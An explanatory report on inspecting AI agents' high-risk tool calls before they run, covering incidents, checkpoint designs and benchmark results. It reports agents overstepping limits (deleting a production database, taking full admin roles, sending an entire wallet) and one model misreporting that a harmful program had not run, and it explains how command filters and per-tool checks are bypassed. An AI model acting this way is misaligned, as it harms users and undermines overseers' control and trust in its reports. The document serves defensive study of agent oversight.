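# Inspecting high-risk AI-agent actions before they run: the conditions and the limits

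## What it means to inspect an agent's action before it runs

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, which can send payments, delete files, restart servers or grant access to accounts. A tool call is the request the agent issues, including all its values, and its effect is whatever the call changes or discloses outside the model. Inspecting an action before it runs means holding the tool call at a checkpoint until a checker (a fixed rule, another AI model or a person) decides what happens to it. Inspection matters most for high-risk actions, whose effects could be serious and are hard or impossible to undo.

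An accident in February 2026 involved an agent with no such checkpoint. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given an experimental agent, Lobstar Wilde, a Twitter account and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000. A stranger created a token in the agent's name and put five percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens, into the same wallet. The agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sent them to people who begged in its replies. One of them asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, then read the wallet's balance and sent the entire balance.

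Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. An earlier session had crashed on a malformed message, and that session held the only record of the 52 million tokens. The agent rebuilt its habits from old conversation logs but not the state of its wallet, so it treated the whole balance as the purchase it had just made. Pash put the loss at roughly $450,000. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* put it at about $250,000, of which the recipient could reportedly sell only $40,000 worth, and found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) notes that blockchain transactions are irreversible. Trading fees later brought the wallet back above $300,000, but the tokens stayed with the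 stranger. A one-line rule capping any single gift at, say, $1,000 would have held the transfer.

Some agents' actions are checked before they run. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model (a classifier) first reviews risky tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, the agent responded to a request for read-only access to billing data by choosing a role with full administrative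 control of the cloud account. Each time, the agent then found a safer approach or asked the user. Anthropic chose these cases, and all three are successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often the classifier misses a dangerous action.

None of those descriptions points to an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, or it may make an honest mistake about how much an action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that it reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic wrote that it did not then see in practice. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was an honest mistake, and by OpenAI's account so were most of the file deletions that users of its GPT-5.6 model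 reported in July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said they mostly happened when users had given the agent full access, with no isolation and no automatic review, and the model deleted the user's home directory instead of a temporary one. A large part of the appeal of checking actions is that a check can stop a dangerous one without determining why the agent attempted it.

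### From request to effect

Payments make a good worked example, although *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an April 2026 note for the International Monetary Fund, described the adoption of agents that start payments as still at an early stage. Suppose an accounts clerk tells an agent to pay Marlow Paper's September invoice. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes how such an instruction becomes an internal goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and finally a concrete operation with every value fixed. For the invoice, the stages look like this.

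| Stage | The invoice | What can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | "Pay Marlow Paper's September invoice" | The clerk narrows or withdraws it |
| Goal | Settle invoice 2291, for €8,400 | The clerk corrects the agent's reading, if the agent displays it |
| Plan | Open the invoice, match it to the order, copy the bank details, create the payment | The clerk rejects the plan |
| Tool call | Send €8,400 from the company's account to a specific account number, today, with reference 2291 | The checkpoint blocks or holds the call |
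| Effect | The money reaches the other account | Nothing in the company's hands; the bank or the recipient would have to return it |

Some payment systems already stop for the user's approval before the agent starts. Fortune (2026) describes a scheme in which the agent's provider converts the user's words into limits that other systems can enforce, and the user then approves those limits. For an agent shopping for a shirt, the limits allowed it to search for 15 minutes but not to buy anything or give another agent authority to buy. The clerk's version might allow one payment of at most €8,400 to Marlow Paper this week. The provider also keeps the user's original wording so that an investigator can later compare it with the limits.

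Early approval takes little effort, but it covers an action whose details are not yet settled. The plan for the invoice includes the step "copy the bank details", but the account number, which a fraudster would want to alter, appears only in the tool call. Wu et al. make the general point that the final operation can differ materially from the request and the plan behind it. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) retells an example from OpenAI's own testing, reported in the documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user told the agent to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them and deleted 5, 6 and 7, possibly destroying unsaved work. A reviewer who had approved "delete three virtual machines" would not have noticed the error, because only the machine numbers differed.

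For this reason, Wu and colleagues place the decisive check at what they call the execution boundary, the last point at which an action can be denied before it affects anything outside the system. In the invoice example, that point lies between the finished payment order and the bank.

### What makes an action high-risk

Holding every tool call would make an agent useless, so someone has to choose which ones to hold. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the choice on three factors: the stakes (how serious a failure would be), reversibility (how easily someone could correct it), and the agent's affordances (what its design enables it to do, such as choosing and combining tools freely). For a single action, the nearest equivalent of affordances is reach, meaning how many systems, accounts or people one call can affect. The kill command across two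 thousand pods had far greater reach than a payment to one supplier.

Anthropic combined severity, reversibility and reach into one score when it graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged. On its scale, irreversible, company-wide harm, such as a leak of the entire source code, scores 10. Deleting rows from a production database (one that serves real customers) scores 7, and overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0.

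It is harder to tell from an action alone whether it can be reversed than such scales suggest. Partnership on AI's examples put financial transactions, deletions and sent messages under "irreversible", a sensible default, but whether anyone can undo a deletion depends on the system that carries it out. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported. According to a post by PocketOS's founder, quoted by ITPro, the agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment. A user who deleted the same data in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your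 database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion ran at once with no undo. Railway managed to recover the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, so the same command is now much less risky.

So the class of an action is a judgement that people make about a particular system, usually in advance and with incomplete knowledge. This is true even when a model does the sorting. People chose what each score means on the 0-to-10 scale that Anthropic had a model apply. The classifier in auto mode has more than twenty default rules on what to block, and users can edit both these rules and the list of places that count as inside the organisation. Anthropic writes that by default this list contains only the code repository in use, so an upload to a company's own storage can count as a leak until somebody adds the storage to the list.

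The people who make these judgements have little guidance. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM and found that their awareness of risk depended on individual judgement, experience with older kinds of AI system and whatever their part of the organisation knew. The developers lacked resources for assessing risk, and they ranked risks largely by the threat to business success. They all worked at one company, but it has an AI ethics board and its own governance tools, so I would not expect smaller firms to do better. For the invoice, somebody in finance has to pick the amount above which a payment counts as high-risk. If they pick €10,000, the €8,400 payment does not count, even if the company has only €9,000 in the bank.

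### Four possible decisions

Once a checkpoint holds an action, the checker can allow it, block it, change it or escalate it.

An allowed call runs as the agent proposed it. If a call is blocked, the agent may still be able to continue the task. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. For example, if a payment to an unknown account is blocked, the agent might look up the supplier's registered account and propose a new payment, which then goes through the checkpoint too.

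Changing an action means letting a modified version through. The checkpoint could schedule the €8,400 payment for tomorrow morning so that the clerk has time to cancel it, or replace an administrator role with a read-only one. Railway's 48-hour delay similarly turns a deletion request into a deletion that the user can still cancel. The modified action may need its own check.

Escalation passes the decision to a person, who must allow, block or change the action. This works only if someone is available. Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running unattended, auto mode ends the process instead.

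### Inspectable, permitted and safe

People often treat "the system checked it" as though it meant "it was all right". Three separate properties are involved.

An action is inspectable if a checker can get the information it needs in time to decide before the action runs, and if the checker's decision determines what runs. An action is permitted if it breaks none of the rules given to the checker. An action is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm, whether or not anyone wrote a rule against that harm.

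Suppose a forged email gives the accounts department "new bank details" for Marlow Paper, and the agent drafts the €8,400 payment to that account. The checkpoint holds the order, with the account number visible, and the company allows payments only to accounts in its supplier register. The payment is inspectable, but it breaks the company's rule and would send the money to a thief.

Suppose the forger wrote a week earlier, and a well-meaning employee has already entered the false account in the register. When the agent proposes the same payment, the amount matches the invoice, the account matches the register and the total is under the limit. The payment is inspectable and permitted, but the money still goes to the forger. The check will also block a safe payment if Marlow Paper really has changed banks and nobody has updated the register.

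Wu and colleagues specify in detail how a system should tie its decision to one exact action. They also state that conforming to the specification does not establish that the evidence is true, that the recorded intent is what the human meant, or that the outcome will be correct. By the same definitions, Lobstar Wilde's transfer was permitted, because it broke no rule the agent had been given.

Inspectability depends on three conditions. Every route to the action's effect must pass through the checkpoint, which security engineers call complete mediation. The checker must be able to tell what the action will do from the material it is given. And only the action the checker approved may run, so that the bank, for example, receives the same payment the checker approved.

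### Rules, models and people

In Claude Code, the three kinds of checker work in sequence, with fixed rules first, a classifier second and a person last. The rules allow tools that only read or search. They also allow edits to files inside the project, because version control keeps the earlier copies. Most actions need no further check. The rest, such as shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the classifier. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway it.

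Rules and models suit different checks on an invoice payment. A rule can compare the account number with the register and the amount with the limit, instantly and consistently, but it cannot tell whether the clerk meant this invoice by "the September invoice". A model can compare the clerk's words with the payment order, though it can misread them. Anthropic instructs its classifier to check whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. Under this test, "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

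A person can go outside the system and call Marlow Paper on a known number to ask whether it has changed banks. In the case of the corrupted register, that call may be the only check that finds the fraud. But it takes minutes, while a rule takes milliseconds, so nobody will make it for every invoice. Anthropic is moving most users to automatic review but still advises them to review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

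## Every route to an effect must pass the checkpoint

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions did not protect PocketOS's database, because the delay covered only the dashboard and the agent used the API. A check can stop only the actions that pass through it. Security engineers worked out the implications for programs half a century ago.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use a resource such as a file. The mechanism must run on every attempt, be impossible for the programs it governs to alter, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes the first requirement among its design principles under the name "complete mediation",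 which means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorised. The paper also recommends that a system refuse any access that nobody has expressly permitted.

For the payment to Marlow Paper, complete mediation means no order reaches the bank without passing the checkpoint. If the agent can also log in to the bank's website, a limit on its payment tool doesn't restrict payments it makes there. The second requirement means the agent can't raise the limit or add an account to the supplier register. The third is easy to meet here, because comparing an amount with a limit takes one line of code.

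The company could instead write the limit into the agent's instructions: "never pay more than €5,000 without asking". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that such a rule meets none of the three requirements. The model may not follow it. The rule reaches the model in the same input as the emails and web pages the agent reads, so text planted there can override it. And nobody can verify the rule in advance, because its effect depends on the behaviour of a neural network. Their argument is about design, and they did not measure how often agents break written rules. A written rule can't serve as the checkpoint, though it still prevents some mistakes if the model usually follows it.

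Moving the check out of the agent's instructions is necessary but not enough. Many safety checks are software libraries that run inside the agent's own program. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, points out that such a library has no more privileges than the agent, so the agent's program can undo any defence it sets up. A separate AI model that reviews actions, like the classifier in Claude Code, can meet the first two requirements if its designers isolate it properly. It meets the third only in part, because nobody can test a large model completely.

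### Where the checkpoint can stand

A checkpoint can go in four main places. The first is the agent framework, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The second is a proxy, a separate program that passes the calls to the tools. The third, at a lower level, is the system call, the request any program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or make a connection. The fourth is the network boundary, where traffic leaves the machine.

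| Position | What a checker can see there | What it cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent framework | The user's task, the tool's name and every value in the call | What the tool does once it is running, including changes to shared files and messages to other local processes; tools and helper agents that nobody connected to the check |
| Proxy in front of the tools | Every call sent through the proxy, from any framework or helper agent | What happens inside the tool; actions that reach the system by another route; data that agents exchange through shared memory |
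| System calls | Files that a program opens, changes or deletes; programs it starts or stops; connections it opens, including those of helper agents in the same environment | The content of encrypted traffic; data passing through memory that processes already share; what another program later does with a shared file |
| Network boundary | Outgoing traffic and, if a proxy decrypts it, the address and content of each request | Local files, communication between local processes and shared memory; what a helper agent on another machine does with a request |

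A checkpoint closer to the effect is harder to avoid, but actions are harder to interpret there. In the framework, the invoice payment appears as €8,400 to a particular account, next to the clerk's request. At the system-call level, the same payment appears as an encrypted connection to a server. A checker there could confirm that the server belongs to the bank, but not that the money is going to Marlow Paper.

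### Inside the agent framework

Many frameworks offer an approval gate, which pauses the agent before a sensitive action until a person decides. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether another action could run during the pause. Five of the six open-source frameworks in the study have such a gate. For each of the five, Khan built a minimal workflow with two actions in the same step, one of which had to wait for approval. The workflows used no AI model, only ordinary functions that logged when each effect occurred. In all five frameworks, the second action ran while the first was still waiting.

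Suppose the agent issues two calls at once, one for the payment to Marlow Paper and one for an email saying the money is on its way. The framework holds the payment for the clerk to review. The clerk rejects it, but the email has already gone. It is debatable whether this is a bug, and Khan leaves that question to the frameworks' maintainers. LangGraph, one of the five frameworks, describes its gate as pausing the whole workflow, so a user could reasonably expect nothing else to happen.

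In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran in the same step as the gate, in parallel with it, took effect during the pause. None of the 694 actions in later steps did. Khan then ran four real models in LangGraph 300 times each, on tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. When Khan sent every action through a separate gate outside the framework, the number fell to zero.

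The 215 is a poor guide to everyday use, because the leak followed every time a model issued the calls together. How often it happens in practice depends on how often models do that. On ten tasks that Khan wrote, GPT-4o did it in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, neither model ever combined a sensitive action with a harmless lookup, though GPT-4o issued two sensitive actions together in 9 of 52 cases. On five tasks that needed two sensitive actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, but no user in them described an action that went ahead while they were deciding. The gap exists, but how much damage it does in practice is unknown.

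Li and colleagues found a different weakness in commercial coding agents, where access checks belonged to individual tools. They ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google), each time in a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs they replaced the model with a script to learn what the software would block whatever a model did. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even with permission checks switched off, but another of its tools could write there. With a real model running the agent, the file ended up outside the folder in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Codex CLI's more restrictive modes rely on a sandbox that the operating system enforces, which is sounder because it applies to the process and not to one tool.

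In all 45 runs across the three products, a helper agent could write outside the project folder exactly when the agent that started it could. Delegation was therefore not a way around the check in these runs, but it also did not narrow the agent's authority. A helper that only has to read invoices would have the same power to pay them as the agent that started it. With permission checks off, all three agents could also edit their own settings files. This bears on Anderson's second requirement, although Li and colleagues did not show that the products would adopt the edited settings.

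These results apply only to particular versions, one model and runs without a user present. Li and colleagues repeated each real-model test only five times and note that a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

### In front of the tools

Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool calls. A gateway that can read MCP can check calls from any framework, so each framework doesn't need its own fix. Son built such a gateway into the kernel (the protected core) of an experimental operating system. The agent's code runs in a sandbox above the kernel and cannot access the gateway's memory.

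Son then listed the routes by which an agent could reach the rest of the system and found 59. The gateway covers 43 of them. Ten more need no check because they only read descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six reach protected resources but are not yet covered, and Son plans to cover them in a later version. An earlier version of the paper claimed full coverage of 123 paths, but Son has withdrawn that claim.

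Of the 49 routes that need a check, 88% have one, but a single open route can be enough for a harmful action. Son wrote both the gateway and the operating system around it, and still had to retract the first count. A company that puts a gateway in front of commercial tools, on an ordinary operating system it did not write, has more routes to find and knows less about where to look. Even the corrected count covers only the system's documented routes. It leaves out flaws in the operating system and data that agents pass to each other through shared memory.

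Covering every route also takes time. In Son's gateway, the model that judges calls takes about a third of a second per call and handles calls from all agents one at a time, so the whole machine can make fewer than three checked calls per second.

### At the level of system calls

A tool may do something its description doesn't mention, and the tool call itself won't show it. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a test in which an agent used a tool that claimed to validate a code change. The tool did so, but it also deleted a system file containing password data, and both the call and its output looked normal. However, a program can delete a file only through a request to the operating system, and AgentBouncer intercepts that request. The kernel passes it to a separate program and waits for a decision before executing it. If no rule or earlier decision applies, an AI model judges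 whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The model rejected this deletion, and the agent still finished its work.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting an agent to act on them: instructions planted in the task, malicious tools, harmful scripts already on the machine, and harmful code in the project itself. Of the resulting 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded against an agent without supervision and 10.59% against one with AgentBouncer. Another defence, Drift, which compares each tool call with a plan, stopped none of the attacks that used malicious tools, existing scripts or project code. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Drift's designers built it for agents with a small set of fixed tools and Joos and Pradel had to adapt it. But the basic result is hard to dispute, because the harmful act never appeared in the tool calls in those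 three kinds of attack.

Checking every system call is difficult because there are so many. An average programming task led to 28,167 decisions about system calls. Sixty prepared rules settled almost 97% of them, and stored decisions settled nearly all the rest, leaving about eight for the model. The model would have needed more than 25 hours per task without the rules and stored decisions. With them, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60.

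The shortcuts weaken the check a little. The model can extend an approval to everything in a folder, and in 2 of the 36 successful attacks, a stored approval of this kind let through a request that the model had never checked. Most of the other successful attacks involved steps that did not look harmful on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Some depended on the content of a write, which AgentBouncer did not show to the model. Joos and Pradel also warn that an agent can save code that another system runs after the agent has finished, so the harm occurs outside the supervised run.

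### At the network boundary

Downloading a software package and sending stolen passwords to a stranger look much the same at the system-call level, because each is an encrypted connection to some address. AgentBouncer therefore also forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the model can judge the full address and the content.

Khan used the network boundary for another purpose, to catch tools that developers forget to connect to the gate. Such a tool's actions would otherwise run unchecked, and nobody would notice. So Khan configured the operating system to let tools connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect to anything else, and a developer has to fix it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's advice that a system should refuse whatever nobody has permitted.

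Network restrictions do not cover effects that stay on the machine. Many accounting systems collect payment files from a shared folder. An agent that can write to that folder can cause a payment without opening a connection, because an unsupervised program later sends the transfer to the bank. Khan tested three local channels: shared files, communication between local processes, and shared memory. An unconfined tool could use all three. A stricter operating-system profile, which denies these operations by default, blocked them all. The profile also blocks legitimate file writes, so Khan added a rule that permits writing only in the tool's own working folder.

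Khan, Son, and Joos and Pradel each tested a system of their own design. For a payment agent, their results suggest combining a check on the tool call, where the amount and the account are visible, with operating-system restrictions that leave the agent no other way to reach the bank or the payment folder.

### The check has to finish first

A checkpoint can fail to stop a harmful action if the action doesn't have to wait for the check to finish. AgentSentinel, another system in Joos and Pradel's comparison, monitors events on the machine and kills the responsible process when a model judges an event to be unsafe. In 24 attacks, it killed the process after the whole harmful effect had occurred, and in 37 more, after part of it had. AgentSentinel correctly identified the deletion of the password file, but the file was already gone.

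Agents that inspect things on their own initiative make the same mistake. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on simulated office work in finance, consulting and law. In one group of tests, the user asked the agent to run a prepared helper program, not knowing that an attacker had replaced it. Claude Opus 5, the most robust model in the study, failed only 2 of 15 such tests. In one failure, it sent the command to run the program and the command to inspect it in the same message. Opus recognised from the inspection that the program was malicious, but by then the program had downloaded and executed code from elsewhere. In the other, Opus ran the program first and left the inspection for later.

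Other models behaved similarly. Claude Sonnet 5 ran a helper program, read its code fifteen messages later and warned the user about it. In its final answer, it denied that the harmful part had run, although the mailbox contained the email that the program had forwarded. GPT-6 Astra tried to read a program, received an error and ran it anyway. In all of these cases, nothing outside the agent made execution wait for the result of the inspection. Yang and colleagues conclude that an inspection "is protective only if its result can gate execution". They selected the cases as illustrations and ran each test once per model, so the cases don't show how common mistimed inspection is.

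The automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI make an action wait for their approval. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure in the reviewing model, including garbled answers, a dropped connection and no answer. Both products blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retrying. A checkpoint that let actions through whenever its reviewer was slow would be convenient, but it would fail when the reviewer had trouble.

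### Users can remove the checkpoint

Anderson's requirements protect the monitor from the programs it governs, but not from the user, who can usually switch it off. In June 2026, when manual approval was still the default in Claude Code, Anthropic examined how users had configured it. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

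Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, such as the program that runs Python code. An interpreter rule looks narrower but allows nearly as much, since an interpreter will run whatever code the agent gives it. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had in effect removed the check on shell commands. If they cover only users who had written a rule, about a quarter of all users had removed it.

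A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Approval fatigue is one likely reason, since users can get hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing those prompts with its automatic classifier, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval had stopped working. But the figures come from settings and recorded behaviour, which are more reliable than survey answers.

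Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team plans in August, deals with part of the problem. It suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so the commands they would have allowed go to the classifier. Narrower rules still apply first, and a command that matches one never reaches the classifier. Auto mode leaves the settings files unchanged, so the broad rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

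## The checker must see what the action will do

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete the files that a project's build can regenerate, then recompile. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". What "make clean" deletes depends on the instructions in the project's Makefile, which the command doesn't include. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that differ only in their Makefiles. In one, the command deletes the "build" folder, which recompiling restores. In the other, it deletes the source code and its entire version history. A checkpoint can hold the command in both projects, but a checker that reads only the request and the command gets the same text each time, so it can't allow the first and block the second except by luck.

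*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in general form. Let H be the full history of an agent's run and π(H) the part of it that a checker can see. Suppose H contains a violation and another history, H′, does not, but π(H) = π(H′). The checker sees the same thing in both cases, so it cannot reliably decide which action should go ahead. A more capable model with the same view has the same difficulty. It can guess, correctly, that most "make clean" commands are harmless and allow them all, but it needs more information to identify the harmful ones.

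### Calls that state their effect

The payment to Marlow Paper is easier to check because the order contains the amount, the account and the date. A file edit is similar because it contains the new text. But even these calls can depend on things they leave out. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested how much the form of an edit matters, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi set the correct result of each edit in advance, expressed the edit in several forms, and then slightly changed many of the files, as a colleague might after an agent reads a file but before it writes to it.

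Some edits gave line numbers, such as "replace lines 40–52". When the code had shifted by one line, 99.1% of these edits changed the wrong lines without raising an error. Edits that quoted the code they were replacing either changed the right place or failed with an error the agent could respond to, as long as the program rejected any quotation that matched more than one place. When the program used the first match instead, about 2% of the edits went wrong without raising an error. Edits that named a function changed a different function of the same name 12.7% of the time, even in files nobody had altered.

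An edit that quotes code gives a checker something to compare with the file, unlike one that gives only a line number. Similarly, an order to pay "supplier 14" sends the money to someone else if an employee renumbers the register, and a checker can't detect the mistake from the order alone. If the order includes the account number and the name "Marlow Paper", a rule can compare the two and refuse a mismatch. However, a checker that refuses when unsure lets fewer actions through. Althoubi's strictest program made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a program that accepted approximate matches.

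Althoubi also built a checker for shell commands. It tests whether the command is well formed, whether the program exists and whether the program accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, or 7% after Althoubi set it to ignore one ambiguous kind of option. The invalid commands were artificial, so these rates may not hold for the mistakes that models really make. More importantly, the checker doesn't test whether a command's effect is harmful, so it passes "make clean" in both projects.

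Each tool could instead carry a description of its effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes a label for the kind of effect, a flag, and a pattern describing the data the tool touches, which takes little work per tool. The Model Context Protocol already has a simpler version, with hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared these hints for 481 tools with their own ratings of how far each tool's effects can be undone, and the two differed for 118 tools. Their ratings are AI-assisted drafts, so a difference doesn't prove that the hint is wrong. A hint is only as reliable as whoever wrote it, and the protocol's specification warns against trusting hints from an untrusted source. The tool in AgentBouncer's tests that deleted a password file would presumably have carried a hint marking it as harmless.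 A single label also can't describe a shell, because a shell runs any command it receives.

### What users see when they approve

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents mishandling files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness that had not yet caused known damage.

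In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed the user a command but not what the command would do to any files. One such prompt showed "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In 52 reports, an automatic filter checked the text of a command but not its effects. A filter that blocks "rm", the usual deletion command, does not stop an agent from deleting files with "unlink", "find -delete" or a line of Python. Some commands on a filter's approved list can also overwrite files if the agent adds certain options.

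These numbers are not rates, because people post about agents that wreck their files and rarely about prompts that worked. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, though Zhong and colleagues reviewed it. More reports (80) involve users who had turned approval off than users who had approved an uninformative prompt. Better prompts would not have directly helped the users who had turned approval off, although Zhong and colleagues argue that repeated uninformative prompts are part of why people turn it off.

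The agents were no better informed than the users. In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the files could be recovered, some of the loss was permanent.

### Running the command in isolation first

For "make clean", a checker could open the Makefile and work out what would happen. It could also let the command run somewhere harmless and look at the result, which is a rehearsal. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this for every shell command a coding agent proposes:

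1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container (an isolated environment with its own files) in which the agent is working. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command in that container and withholds the output, so the agent cannot read a password before the check is over.
3. Meanwhile, a tracing program records the files that the command and its subprocesses open or change, the programs they start and the connections they attempt.
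4. Caper condenses the trace into a short report. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output and any reading of credentials. For small text files it includes the lines that changed, but it never includes the value of a password.
5. A language model reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow or block.
6. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If the model blocks it, Caper discards the container, starts a new one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

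So in a rehearsal, the inspection comes after the action runs but before anyone releases its effects. This is acceptable only if the isolation holds, which Wu, Chen and colleagues assume.

A raw trace is far too long for a model to read at every step. In tests, the median size was 62.5 KB for a trace and 0.9 KB for a report. In one case, the agent ran a script called "check-deps.py", whose name suggests that it checks a project's dependencies. According to the report, the script had read the file where the project keeps its passwords and then tried to connect to three network addresses. The model blocked it. In another case, the agent ran "make migrate" to update a database, as the user had asked. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, because the command also dropped three tables. After the model blocked the command, the agent made a backup and ran only the migration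 script, which did no damage.

### How well Caper worked

Wu, Chen and colleagues used two benchmarks. SABER contributes 682 tasks in which an agent that naively carries out an ordinary development request causes a specific harm, such as leaking a password or weakening a security setting. They built the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects by Zhong and colleagues. In its tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The tool may be a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

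Each of the 102 dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, except for the tool's code. Blocking the command in a twin counts as a mistake, so a checker can't get a perfect score by blocking everything.

| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
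| CARE (rules on the command's text, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (safety model) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (safety model) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (safety model) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS (the agent sees its changes and can undo them) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
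| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On the tasks with hidden harm, the five systems that read only text did little good. Qwen3Guard has a perfect record on the twins because it blocked nothing in that benchmark. More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than with no approval. TS-Guard blocked 39% of the commands it saw but caught the harmful command in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. This may be because it often stopped the agent from examining the tool before running it.

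The two Claude Code rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the approval step. Both used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent model and GPT-5.6 Luna as the checking model, so comparing them isolates the value of the effects report well. But Anthropic's customers use neither model in Claude Code, so 62.7% does not measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

The false-block rate of 1.0% also covers only easy cases. In the twins, the tool does exactly what the user asked and damages nothing, so the right answer is obvious once the checker has the report. On SABER, Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands and at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. SABER has no twins, so it isn't clear how many of those blocks were mistakes. Some probably were, since the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks under Caper, compared with 57.4% with no approval step.

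The median wait for a decision was 3.2 seconds, which adds up to more than half a minute per task at about ten checks per task. The snapshot, the tracing and the clean-up added half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one. The model calls cost about $0.019 per task, compared with $0.006 for the agent alone. Most of that increase comes from having a model check commands at all, since the same checker without the effects report cost $0.017.

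### Predicting effects instead of observing them

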